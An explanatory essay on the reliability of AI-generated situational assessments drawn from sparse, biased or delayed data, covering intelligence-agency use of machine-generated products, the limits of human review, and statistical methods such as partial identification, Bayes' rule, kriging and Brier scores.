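# Reliability of AI-generated situational assessments drawn from sparse data without human review

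## What an automated situational assessment is and how it is produced

A situational assessment is a statement of what is happening across an area: which districts have cholera, which bridges collapsed in an earthquake, or where an army is massing. Its makers infer it from partial observations and expect someone to act on it. Military staffs, relief agencies and coast guards have long produced these assessments by hand. Software now does some or all of the inference and writing, and some assessments reach decision-makers before anyone has checked them against the evidence.

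In *AI and Expertise*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes all intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot inspect a foreign missile or sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting, so they already rely on an intelligence service to observe such things and interpret them. Automation delegates both tasks again, from the analyst to a machine.

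### From sensor to summary

Producing an assessment takes five steps. As an example, suppose an army may be moving missile launchers to a border, and fifty sites along it could each hide one.

An automated situational assessment starts with sensing, when a satellite, a seismometer, a drone or an informant records something. If satellites photograph ten of fifty sites, the data contain nothing about the other forty, or about the ten before and after the picture. The ten are not a random sample either, because people point satellites where they already expect trouble. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which derives intelligence from satellite and other imagery, treats this choice as a specialist skill. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (2025), the NGA's director until November 2025, described analysts and collectors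 working around the clock to predict where to point the satellites next. An adversary's choices also affect what sensors record. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, the transcript of a conversation from late 2024, a questioner asked Whitworth about mobile launchers disguised as civilian vehicles. He answered that mobile targets remain hard to collect on, to interpret and to report in time.

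Software then searches the recordings for signals, meaning patterns that might matter. This is difficult mostly because the objects are so small. Whitworth told the same audience that a traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the picture in an airport face check, whereas his agency looks for objects that fill 0.00002 percent of the view, a figure he said he had blurred a little. In an image of 100 million pixels, that is twenty pixels. The software learns what to look for from examples marked by human analysts, some of whom have thirty or forty years of practice.

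A detector usually gives each candidate event a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a candidate counts. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, which are reported events that did not occur, and a higher one produces more misses, which are events that occurred but were not reported. The system drops candidates below the threshold from every later step, even though several weak signals at neighbouring sites might together have indicated an event.

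Few public figures show how well this step works. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding objects in imagery, began in 2017, and NGA took over its imagery work in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven distinguishes objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". An older account, *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, reports that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. The 60 percent figure is a poor guide to current models, and it covers identifying single objects in images, a much narrower task than assessing a whole border.

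Next, the system has to match signals to events. Four of the ten photographs show something launcher-shaped. These could be four launchers, or three if one drove overnight from one site to another. The same problem arises in the automatic stage of nuclear-test monitoring, which groups tremors from different stations into single explosions or earthquakes, and in any system that combines pictures with text. One NGA tool uses commercial imagery, shipping notices and port websites to assess the condition of harbours. A tool of that kind can assign a report of damage to the wrong pier, or count three articles copied from one wire story as three confirmations. The merged result usually no longer shows where individual signals disagreed.

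Association can also fail because analysts have the decisive picture but nothing to connect it to. Whitworth said at the Council that most of his agency's discoveries come well after the original collection, when a hint from another source sends analysts back to the archive.

The fourth step estimates the state of the places nobody observed. Four of the ten observed sites looked occupied, so a simple system assumes the same share for the other forty, adds sixteen, and estimates twenty launchers in total. A better system would also use a prior, which is an estimate of what is likely before seeing the current observations, based on information such as past deployments or road quality. NGA's warning analysts do something similar when they establish a baseline of normal behaviour and equipment, look for departures from it and try to predict the next one. A prior helps as long as the world still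 resembles the past it was based on, but when an army does something for the first time, the prior pulls the estimate back towards what used to be normal.

The difference between what was seen and what was inferred disappears here, since a map can easily show both in the same colour. People can preserve the difference if they make a deliberate effort. For example, Whitworth described a daily 8:45 meeting that always opens with a graphic of what the agency knows and does not know about the chance of escalation towards nuclear weapons.

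In the last step, a template or a language model turns the estimate into words. Even plain image software "sometimes renders automatic findings and text", according to the *Whitworth transcript* (2024), and in September 2025 Whitworth said that Maven would start sending commanders wholly machine-generated intelligence built on language models by June 2026. In the invented case, the summary might read, "The army has moved launchers into about twenty border sites." A reader could not tell from that sentence that satellites photographed ten sites, that four showed something, and that two of the four may be the same vehicle. A language model can also introduce errors by dropping a "possibly" or adding a plausible detail that no observation supports. The safeguard is provenance, a record of which source supports which statement. Without it, a reader who doubts the summary has to redo the analysis.

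Errors grow along this chain because each step treats the previous step's output as correct. One false alarm among the ten photographs adds five launchers to the final total, one at the photographed site and four at sites that no satellite photographed. If a single launcher moved and the system counted it twice, the estimate should be fifteen instead of twenty. Readers cannot detect either mistake from the finished sentence.

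### Sparse, degraded and delayed data

Three different shortages can lie behind a bad assessment, and they call for different remedies.

Sparse data are observations that cover only a small part of the area, period or population being assessed. Photographs of ten sites out of fifty are sparse data, however sharp the pictures. Degraded data are blurred, noisy, corrupted or deliberately falsified, like a photograph of a launcher disguised as a delivery lorry. Delayed data may be complete and accurate but arrive too late. For example, a killing in a village without telephone coverage might first appear in a conflict database two weeks afterwards. The reporting delay is the time between an event and its first appearance in the data.

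More observations fix sparse data, but they do little against an opponent who is fooling the sensor, where a different kind of sensor would help more. The remedy for delay is to wait, or to correct for the usual lag if it is known. All three problems can look the same to someone reading the finished assessment. An empty square on the map may mean that nothing happened, that nobody was watching, that the image was unusable, or that the report has not arrived yet.

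### What it means for an assessment to be right

Scoring an assessment requires ground truth, the best available independent record of what happened. For the launchers, this might be an inspection on foot or the army's own movement orders, if those ever become available. Such records also have gaps and errors. For much of what situational assessments describe, ground truth is available only months later, if at all.

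Counting false alarms and misses against that record shows how often a system errs, but not whether its stated confidence can be trusted. That depends on calibration, the match between stated probability and observed frequency. If a system makes a hundred claims at 80 percent and about eighty prove true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only sixty prove true, it is overconfident, meaning that it gives higher probabilities, or narrower ranges, than its record justifies. A commander can work with a system that often reports low confidence, as long as its probabilities are well calibrated. A system that is right more often but attaches 95 percent to every claim may be more dangerous, because the commander cannot use its stated confidence to tell which claims are more likely to be wrong.

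### Who checks, and what they can see

Officials often answer worries about automation by saying that a human is "in the loop". LegalTech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), one attendee's account of a conference on intelligence and AI, describes a shift to a human "on the loop", with officers managing teams of software agents. Neither phrase makes clear what the human sees or when, and the two can cover at least four different arrangements.

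The most minimal of these involves no review at all. The volume of detections makes this nearly unavoidable for the early steps of the chain. Whitworth spoke in 2025 of millions of detections a day, and his agency employs about 16,000 people. At two million a day, every employee would have to check 125 detections daily. Automation also shrinks the group that could do any checking. Whitworth said that an Army team of twenty using Maven matched or outperformed an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand people.

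In review after release, the system issues the assessment first and a person corrects it later. Earthquake early warning works this way because warnings have only seconds to go out before the shaking arrives. The corrections help improve the archive and the system, but they come too late for readers who have already acted on the assessment.

A reviewer who sees only the summary can catch a contradiction, a wrong date or a claim that sounds absurd, but cannot notice that the "launcher" in the fourth photograph was a crane. Anyone who buys finished analysis without the underlying images has the same limitation, and the market for such analysis is growing. NGA buys analyses, while a sister agency buys the images, and Whitworth told the Council that the gap between a pixel and an analysis is "getting really narrow". Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence,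 NGA’s Commercial Chief Says* reports that 85 to 90 percent of contracts in Luno, the agency's programme for unclassified commercial analysis, involve some form of AI.

An assessment has full human review only if a person can see the underlying evidence, including the photographs, the reports and the tremors, and can correct or stop the assessment before anyone uses it. Even then, the reviewer may not see all the evidence. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that computer vision now runs over the images first and helps analysts know which ones to look at, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. An analyst working from such a selection will catch many false alarms but won't catch what the software missed in images that nobody opened.

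### Machine-made products already in circulation

Some assessments are already issued without prior human review. At a Washington technology fair in June 2025, Whitworth disclosed that NGA puts a standard frame around certain products, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him saying that what the reader sees "has not been touched by human hands". He wanted combatant commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions.

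The label includes a matrix showing whether a machine disseminated the product or interpreted the image. Automating these tasks is very different, because a machine that only forwards an analyst's finding can hardly get the finding wrong. Whitworth's phrase "100 percent machine-generated" must therefore describe some labelled products better than others, and nobody outside the readership can tell how many it describes well. An agency spokesperson told Breaking Defense that NGA could not release the template or its full wording, and that software also fills in the label.

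Whitworth did say that a model may need to accept a human double-check in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. He defines his agency's entire mission with the same three terms, so it is unclear which products go out without human review. My guess is that they may be routine counts of ships and aircraft that somebody examines before they feed into a warning or a strike.

NGA vets some of the models through an accreditation scheme, which it began as a pilot in 2024. The scheme has four levels. The lowest covers documentation, the training regimen and the certification of the people involved, and the second examines the training data. Evaluators don't compare a model's outputs with its inputs until level three, and Whitworth expected nobody to reach level four for a while. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them in use in Maven. The scheme is sensible, but it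 certifies models rather than the labelled products made with them. The public still has no error rate for those products, no count of them, and no information on whether anyone checks them against ground truth afterwards.

The evidence on the CIA is thinner. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Accounts differ on how much the software did alone. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human took part, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. The event's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project, used a much weaker term, "AI-assisted", in its own summary, *AI+Intelligence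 Summit*. Together, these accounts show at most that software produced the text without an analyst directing it. It is unclear whether an officer compared the text with its sources before it went out.

Ellis's reassurances do not resolve this. He said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) adds that humans would stay in the process, but both remarks concern assistants that the agency plans to build into its analysts' software over the next two years, not the report. LegalTech Monitor calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the branch that runs human sources. If that is right, the report may have only passed on collected information, without assessing a situation.

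At the same event Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, argued for letting analysts experiment widely while keeping unrefined output away from policymakers. The agency has not said whether the first report was one of these experiments or went to policymakers. In a speech about technology that June, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), the CIA's director promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" and did not mention the report. The agency has not disclosed the report's subject, sources, readers or accuracy.

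## What fragmentary data can and cannot establish

An estimate for fifty border sites based on satellite photographs of ten requires an assumption about the other forty. In simple cases, a line of arithmetic can show which part of the estimate comes from the observations and which from the assumption.

### Missing reports

Suppose an earthquake strikes a region of 1,000 villages. By evening, 50 have reported, 20 of them with serious damage. A relief agency wants to know what share of all the villages is damaged.

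If the 50 villages are a random sample, the best estimate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The standard error, which is the typical error due to random sampling, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way. With a small correction because the sample covers a twentieth of the region, that range is roughly 27 to 53%.

Villages rarely report at random, though. One has lost its phone mast, and another has a mayor with a satellite phone. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, works out what data can establish when nobody knows why some of them are missing. He splits the population into the observed and the unobserved:

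overall share = (share among reporting villages × fraction reporting) + (share among silent villages × fraction silent)

For the earthquake this is 0.40 × 0.05 + q × 0.95, where q is the damaged share among the 950 silent villages. The reports contain no information about q, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall share therefore lies between 2%, if only the 20 known villages are damaged, and 97%, if all 950 silent ones are damaged too. The range is 95 points wide because 95% of the villages are silent. Econometricians call a quantity "partially identified" when the data and the assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

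The same reasoning applies to damage grades. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the limits for outcomes with several levels by giving every missing case the lowest level, then the highest. If the 50 villages average 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, the regional average could be anywhere from 1.08 to 4.88.

More data of the same kind would narrow only the range that assumes a random sample. In a region ten times as large, with 500 reports and 200 damaged villages among them, that range shrinks to about 36 to 44%, while the range without assumptions stays at 2 to 97%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives a real example from election polling. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions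 about the people who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

Pollsters get from there to a usable number by assuming that data are "missing at random", meaning that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value. In the earthquake, this assumption sets q to 40%. Data are "missing not at random" when the two are connected, for example because damage cuts the phone lines.

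The agency can also make an assumption weaker than randomness. If it assumes that the silent villages' damage rate is within 20 percentage points of the reporting villages' rate, q lies between 20 and 60%, and the overall share between 21 and 59%. If it assumes only that silent villages fared no better than the others, the overall share is between 40 and 97%. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility," stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but less reason to believe them.

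The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that the assumption that reports are missing at random becomes more plausible as investigators record more background facts about each case. An agency could compare mountain villages that sent no reports only with reporting mountain villages of similar size and building material. Dominitz and Manski reply that nothing guarantees this in general. If strong shaking in the earthquake both damages houses and topples phone masts, two villages that match on altitude, size and building material can still differ in how strongly they were shaken.

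Nobody can allocate tents based on a range of 2 to 97%. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and then abandoned them because they were often so conservative. But the width reflects the limits of the evidence, and narrowing the range requires more data or added assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how far each one shrinks the bounds, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they believe.

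A decision doesn't require a single estimate. Minimax regret, a rule that Dominitz and Manski discuss, means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If the agency must name one figure and makes no assumptions, the midpoint of 49.5% can be wrong by at most 47.5 points, whereas 40% can be wrong by 57.

Most software makes the strong assumption implicitly. Dominitz and Manski found that machine-learning methods usually delete incomplete cases or fill them in as though values were missing at random, and found no published use of partial identification. That has since begun to change. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes a neural network trained on synthetic examples to output bounds, but it deals with cause and effect in tabular data, which is a quite different problem from mapping damage.

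Randomly sampling the silent villages would narrow the range without relying on an untested assumption. Suppose a helicopter visits 30 of them, chosen at random, and finds 21 damaged. That puts q at 70%, with a 95% range of about 54 to 86%, and the overall share at 53 to 84%. Thousands of extra volunteers could not narrow the range this way, and in this example the 30 visits also show that the original 40% was far too low.

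### When silence is a signal

Voluntary reports can give a badly misleading estimate of damage across a region. Suppose 50 of 1,000 villages report, 20 of them damaged and 30 undamaged. If undamaged villages are three times as likely to report because their phones still work, the reports fit a region where 67% of villages are damaged. In that case, 20 of 667 damaged villages reported (3%), compared with 30 of 333 undamaged ones (9%). If damaged villages are three times as likely to report because they need help, the same 50 reports fit a region where 18% are damaged.

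Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, use an exact formula for errors of this kind:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between responding and the quantity being measured, N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity in the population. In both earthquake scenarios the correlation has a magnitude of 0.13, which is too weak for anyone on the ground to notice, yet the estimate is off by 27 points in one and 22 in the other.

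In large populations, the square-root multiplier can be large. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from US adults. By May 2021 it overestimated first-dose vaccination by 17 percentage points, although its margin of error was too small to see on a graph. With some 255 million adults, the square root of the ratio of nonrespondents to respondents is about 32, so a correlation of around 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is enough to produce that error. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the weekly responses were as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

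*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the survey's designers, argues that for questions such as where to send resources, the effective sample was thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. This defence is reasonable in principle, since a bias that is equal everywhere cancels out when places are compared, but it held up unevenly in practice. The survey's ranking of states agreed with official figures at only 0.31 in March 2021 and 0.78 in May, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. India had a similar problem with the totals. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 responses, against 14% for one with 2,700.

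If reporting and damage are connected, a lack of reports is itself informative. *Application of Mobile Signaling Data in Determining the Seismic Influence Field* counted devices within 50 km of the epicentre of China's 2017 Jiuzhaigou earthquake. The number of WiFi devices fell 46%, from 597,533 on the evening before to 321,410 on the evening of the earthquake. In Georgia Tech's *Silence to Sound* (2018), John Taylor, whose team compared Twitter activity with official damage assessments, draws attention to areas where people had been posting and then stopped.

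In other cases, a lack of reports can mean that people felt nothing. "Did You Feel It?", a US Geological Survey website, maps earthquakes from reports that residents send in. Eos, a geoscience news magazine, notes that the site had always left out postcodes with no reports. A study described by the Seismological Society of America (2017) found that including them improves the maps. This is probably because people who felt nothing seldom report it.

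Software therefore needs information about how missing data would normally arrive. A sudden drop in automatic signals, such as those from phones, suggests trouble. Missing volunteer reports are weaker evidence and may suggest calm. Neither inference is reliable on its own, because a power cut can stop signals from an undamaged town, and some reports are just late.

In a war, recorded killings can fall while actual killings rise, because violence can drive away the people who record them. If observers record 60% of 100 killings in December and 30% of 150 in January, the recorded count falls from 60 to 45 while killings rise by half. Something similar seems to have happened in the Syrian governorate of Hama. Ball (2016), in *Why Just Counting the Dead in Syria Won't Bring Them Justice*, reports that recorded killings there fell between December 2012 and January 2013, while the estimated total,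 including unrecorded deaths, rose. He suggests that fighting may have kept observers out, or that secret executions increased.

Small events are more likely to go unrecorded than large ones. Price and Ball (2014), in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, cite a comparison of two databases of violence in Iraq, one from the US military and one built largely on media reports. Of the events that killed 20 or more people, 94.1% probably appeared in both databases, compared with 17.4% of those that killed one person. In Tartus, a Syrian governorate, three of four lists of the dead show little violence before or after an alleged massacre in May 2013. The fourth shows killings rising month by month for a year beforehand. An AI system given only the first three lists would describe an isolated massacre in an otherwise calm governorate.

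### Rare events

Even when software examines every part of a map, most of the places it flags can be false alarms if what it is looking for is rare. Suppose 10 of a map's 10,000 cells contain a burned village, and the software finds 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the other cells. It will produce 9 true detections and about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged cells will contain a burned village.

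Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form. The probability that a cell both contains the event and gets a flag is the probability of the event times the probability of a flag given the event. Dividing by the total probability of a flag yields the probability of the event given a flag:

P(event | flag) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.083

The detector is useful if someone checks its flags, because it narrows the search from 10,000 cells to 109 and misses only one village. It classifies 99% of cells correctly, although software that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. A map that showed the unchecked flags as burned villages would be mostly wrong. For even half the flags to be true without losing detections, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

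Writing the rule in odds separates the prior from the evidence. The odds before the flag are 1 to 999. A flag is 90 times as likely in a cell with a burned village as in one without (0.9 divided by 0.01). Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. A blurred image might have a likelihood ratio of just 2, while two independent flags would have a combined ratio of 90 × 90, or 8,100.

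| Probability before the evidence | After weak evidence (ratio 2) | After one flag (ratio 90) | After two independent flags (ratio 8,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 48% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 91% | 99.9% |

When evidence is weak, the final probability stays close to the prior, so two analysts whose priors differ by a factor of 100 end up with probabilities that differ by a factor of 90. Two independent flags bring them close to agreement.

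Estimates of shares behave the same way. Suppose a system's prior estimate is that 10% of villages are damaged, and this prior has the weight of 100 observed villages. If reports from five villages show four damaged, the estimate rises only to 14/105, or 13%. If reports from 500 villages show 400 damaged, it rises to 68%. Priors usually come from past records, so a system trained on lists that miss most single killings will start with a low estimate of how many occur.

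Finding no cases in a sample also doesn't rule out cases elsewhere. Suppose 50 randomly chosen villages report no cholera. If a share p of all villages is affected, the chance that all 50 are clear is (1 − p)^50, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/50. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) discusses this "rule of three", which gives a 95% range of zero to 3/n when n observations contain no cases. Here up to 6% of villages, or 60 of the 1,000, could have cholera.

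They also warn that many recorded zeros are not real. Insurance records omit burglaries of uninsured people, so a poor area can look safe. To correct for this, they use a model in which a zero can mean either that nothing happened in a place or that the data exclude it. Suppose map cells average one violent event each, scattered at random, and nobody watches 30% of them. About 37% of watched cells have no event, so 56% of all cells look empty (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.37). About a third of those empty-looking cells had at least one event.

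### Observations that share an error

In the table, the probability rises from 8% to 89% only if the two detectors make errors independently. If both detectors analyze the same image and the same shadow triggers a false alarm in both, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 8%.

Partial overlap has a simple formula when every pair of observations has the same correlation r. The variance of an average of n such observations is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), where independent observations would give σ²/n. So n correlated observations are worth only

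n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. One hundred reports with r = 0.1 are worth 100/10.9, or about 9. A damage estimate of 40% from 100 independent reports has a margin of about 10 points either way. With that mild correlation the margin is 32 points. Collecting more of the same barely helps, since a thousand reports are worth 9.9 and no number of them can be worth more than 1/r, which is 10.

A collection of reports can have both shared variation and bias. This effective sample size accounts only for shared variation, whereas the figure of fewer than 10 that Bradley and colleagues calculated also accounts for bias.

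Correlation is hard to detect from reports of a single event. If forty villages repeat the same rumour, their reports all shift in the same direction, and the spread among them does not reveal the shift. The reports also agree more closely than independent ones would, so a system that bases its confidence on agreement will be most confident where confidence is least justified. Estimating the correlation, r, requires past events with known outcomes or a record of where each report came from.

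Shared faults matter even more for equipment. Suppose each of three sensors fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But suppose half of each sensor's failures come from a common cause that disables all three, such as a power cut or a bad software update. Each sensor still fails 1% of the time, but all three fail together about 0.5% of the time, 5,000 times as often as if the failures were independent. Adding a fourth sensor on the same power supply barely changes that 0.5%. The same arithmetic applies when the failure is a false report of an explosion, and then three agreeing sensors look like confirmation.

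Dependence also affects capture-recapture, the best-known method for estimating deaths that nobody recorded, which Ball used for Syria. The method relies on the overlap between lists. In its simplest form, if one list has 200 names, a second has 150, and 60 names are on both, then the second list caught 60 of the first list's 200, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all deaths, the total is 150/0.3, or 500, although the lists together name only 290 people. But if both lists draw names from the same hospital, the overlap might be 100, and the estimate would drop to 300 even though the same number of people died. With more than two lists, as in Syria, statisticians can model some of this dependence. Ball's estimate of nearly 18,000 deaths in government prisons came from four lists and had a 95% range of 13,409 to 18,713.

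### Between the sensors

Mapmakers usually fill gaps in their data with estimates based on nearby measurements. The standard statistical method is kriging, named after Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer who estimated ore grades from scattered boreholes. Machine-learning researchers call essentially the same method Gaussian process regression. It assumes that nearby places are similar and that the similarity fades with distance. The estimate for an unmeasured point is a weighted combination of the measurements and the overall average, and closer measurements get more weight.

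Suppose water depth across a flooded plain averages 2 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the correlation between depths at two points d kilometres apart is ρ = e^(−d/10). If a single gauge reads 4 metres, the best estimate of the depth d kilometres away is 2 + ρ × (4 − 2) metres, with an error variance of 1 − ρ².

At 1 km the correlation is 0.90, so the estimate is 3.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.43. At 10 km the correlation is 0.37, and the estimate is 2.7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.93. At 30 km the estimate is 2.1 metres with a standard deviation of almost 1. This is essentially the prior, the estimate anyone would have made without a gauge, but the map shows it as if it were a measurement.

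A map of the estimates alone also looks smoother than a real flood, because averaging removes peaks that no gauge recorded. If water above 3.5 metres is deadly, every village 10 km from the gauge looks safe with an estimate of 2.7 metres, yet each has about a 21% chance of deadly water. On average, about 21 of every 100 such villages would be in danger, and the map would mark none of them. A second map showing the standard deviation, or the chance of exceeding 3.5 metres, would reveal this risk.

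Even the variance may be unreliable. Once the correlation rule is fixed, the variance depends only on the gauges' locations, not on their readings. If correlation actually fades over 3 km rather than the assumed 10 km, the standard deviation 5 km from the gauge is 0.98 metres, but the software reports 0.80. A few gauges provide little data for estimating that distance. The rule also fails at a levee, because two points 200 metres apart can be on opposite sides of it.

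Interpolation is most misleading when the worst-hit places send no data. If the strongest shaking destroys the nearest sensors, the software estimates the missing values from calmer places around them, and the map shows moderate shaking where the damage is greatest. A sparse population can lead to the same error even when no sensors are destroyed. *Rapid Learning of Earthquake Felt Area and Intensity Distribution* describes maps drawn from internet searches about earthquakes in China. When the epicentre was in a sparsely populated area, the searches came from distant towns, and the maps failed to highlight the true disaster area.

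### When a few observations are enough

In the same study, just 161 searches were enough to outline the area shaken hardest by a magnitude 5.5 earthquake in Xinjiang in May 2017, because they all came from Tashkurgan, a town very close to the epicentre. This was partly luck, since if the town had been 80 km away, the same number of searches would have produced a map that looked just as certain but showed the wrong area.

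A small sample can estimate an overall share without relying on luck if it is chosen at random. Fifty randomly chosen villages give almost as precise an estimate of the share damaged in a region of 100,000 villages as in a region of 1,000, because precision depends mainly on the number sampled. While the much larger Facebook survey was misestimating vaccination rates, a panel of about 1,000 people per wave, recruited from postal addresses, produced ranges that included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. But a random sample can't identify which of the villages outside it are damaged.

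Physical laws can make a few observations sufficient, because they rule out nearly every alternative before any data arrive. An earthquake sends out fast P waves, which travel through the crust at roughly 6 km a second, and slower S waves, which travel at roughly 3.5. If they reach a station 10 seconds apart, the earthquake was about 84 km away (10 divided by 1/3.5 − 1/6). For a shallow earthquake, that distance puts the source on a circle around the station. A second station narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third shows which point is right. Three stations can locate an event anywhere in a region of thousands of square kilometres, even though almost all of it has no instruments, because the waves travel at much the same speeds throughout.

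Stable habits can also help fill gaps in sparse data. If a fishing fleet has left port every weekday for ten years, one picture of an empty harbour on a Tuesday morning is decent evidence that the fleet is at sea. A habit is a much weaker basis for inference than a physical constraint such as wave speed, because people can change it, and an opponent who knows about it has a reason to. If pictures cover only ten of fifty border sites, no law connects those ten to the other forty, and an army may choose to operate at the forty precisely because nobody is watching them.

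Whether a few observations are enough depends on the strength of the rule that links them to what was not observed, and the observations used to make an estimate often cannot test that rule. For example, if an earthquake's depth is unknown as well as its position on the map, distances from three stations are only just enough to locate it, and many wrong readings will still fit some location. It takes a fourth station to reveal a faulty clock or a wrong wave speed, because its reading can fail to fit the location calculated from the other three.

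## Methods for measuring and stating uncertainty

Nobody can tell from one outcome whether a stated probability was right. If a system gives an 80% chance that a bridge has collapsed and the bridge is still standing, the system may have been overconfident, or this may have been one of the 20% of cases in which the bridge survives. Testing probabilities takes many claims with known outcomes. Several of the standard tests come from weather forecasting, where forecasters find out within a day whether it rained.

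### Checking stated probabilities

A reliability diagram compares stated probabilities with what happened. An evaluator groups past claims by stated probability, calculates the share of each group that proved true, and plots that share against the stated probability. If the system is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. If it is overconfident, the points at the high end fall below the diagonal.

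Points on a calibration plot can also fall off the diagonal by chance. A perfectly calibrated system that makes ten claims at 80% confidence will get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. If it makes a hundred such claims, it will almost never get sixty or fewer right, so the same gap would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

The diagram can also depend on how the forecasts are grouped. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined rain forecasts for 86 days in Niamey, Niger, and found that the diagram for one forecasting method changed drastically between nine, ten and eleven groups. Their alternative derives the groups from the data. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges adjacent ones wherever a higher forecast came with less frequent rain, until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. With enough data, the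 resulting curve approaches the true one, provided that higher forecasts go with more frequent rain and that this relation stays fixed. The margins of error around the curve also assume that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable, which is doubtful for neighbouring villages in the same war.

The Brier score condenses a record of this kind into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

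Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the system separates places where the event occurred from places where it did not. Uncertainty depends only on the event's frequency, f, and equals f × (1 − f).

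Suppose three systems assess the same ten villages, six of which rebels have attacked. The uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three.

| Stated probability of an attack | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all ten villages | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.3625 |
| 60% for all ten villages | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five villages (four attacked), 40% for the other five (two attacked) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

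The overconfident system does worse than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. The system that says 60% everywhere is perfectly calibrated but useless to a patrol that has to choose a village. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out that machine-learning practitioners routinely report only the total score, which hides the difference between poor calibration and poor resolution. The difference matters because an engineer can often fix poor calibration by adjusting the probabilities afterwards, while poor resolution usually calls for better data or a better model.

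The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true probability is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is zero only when p equals q, so exaggeration and excessive caution both worsen the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The share of correct yes-or-no calls lacks this property because 51% and 99% count as the same call.

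Stating honest probabilities gives the best Brier score only on average, and only if the records of what happened are accurate. If the records miss half of the attacks, a system that predicts recorded attacks will tend to score better than one that predicts actual attacks. Scores also can't be compared between regions, because they depend on how common the events are. If one map cell in 1,000 contains a burned village, a system that states 0.1% for every cell scores about 0.001, where 0 is perfect, without identifying which cells contain burned villages.

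### Scoring ranges

Many assessments give a range instead of a probability, such as "between 30 and 90 destroyed homes". Counting how often the truth falls inside is not enough, since a range from zero to a million would nearly always contain it. The interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend for epidemic forecasts, adds up the width of the range and a penalty for misses:

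interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the range)

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, and the distance is zero if the truth lies inside it. The share of outcomes that should fall outside the range is α, so an 80% range has α = 0.2 and a penalty of 10 points for each home by which it misses. The score is proper if the range runs between the matching percentiles, which are the 10th and 90th for an 80% range.

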